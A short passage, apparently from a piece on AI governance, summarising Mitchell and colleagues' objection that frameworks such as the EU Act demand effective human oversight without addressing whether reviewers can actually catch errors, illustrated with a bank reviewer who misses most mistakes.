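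Mitchell and colleagues raise a different objection, that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but hardly address whether they realistically can. The EU Act requires effective oversight but doesn't specify what share of errors a reviewer must catch. A bank could appoint a trained and authorised reviewer who still misses most errors, and would find out only by testing that reviewer.
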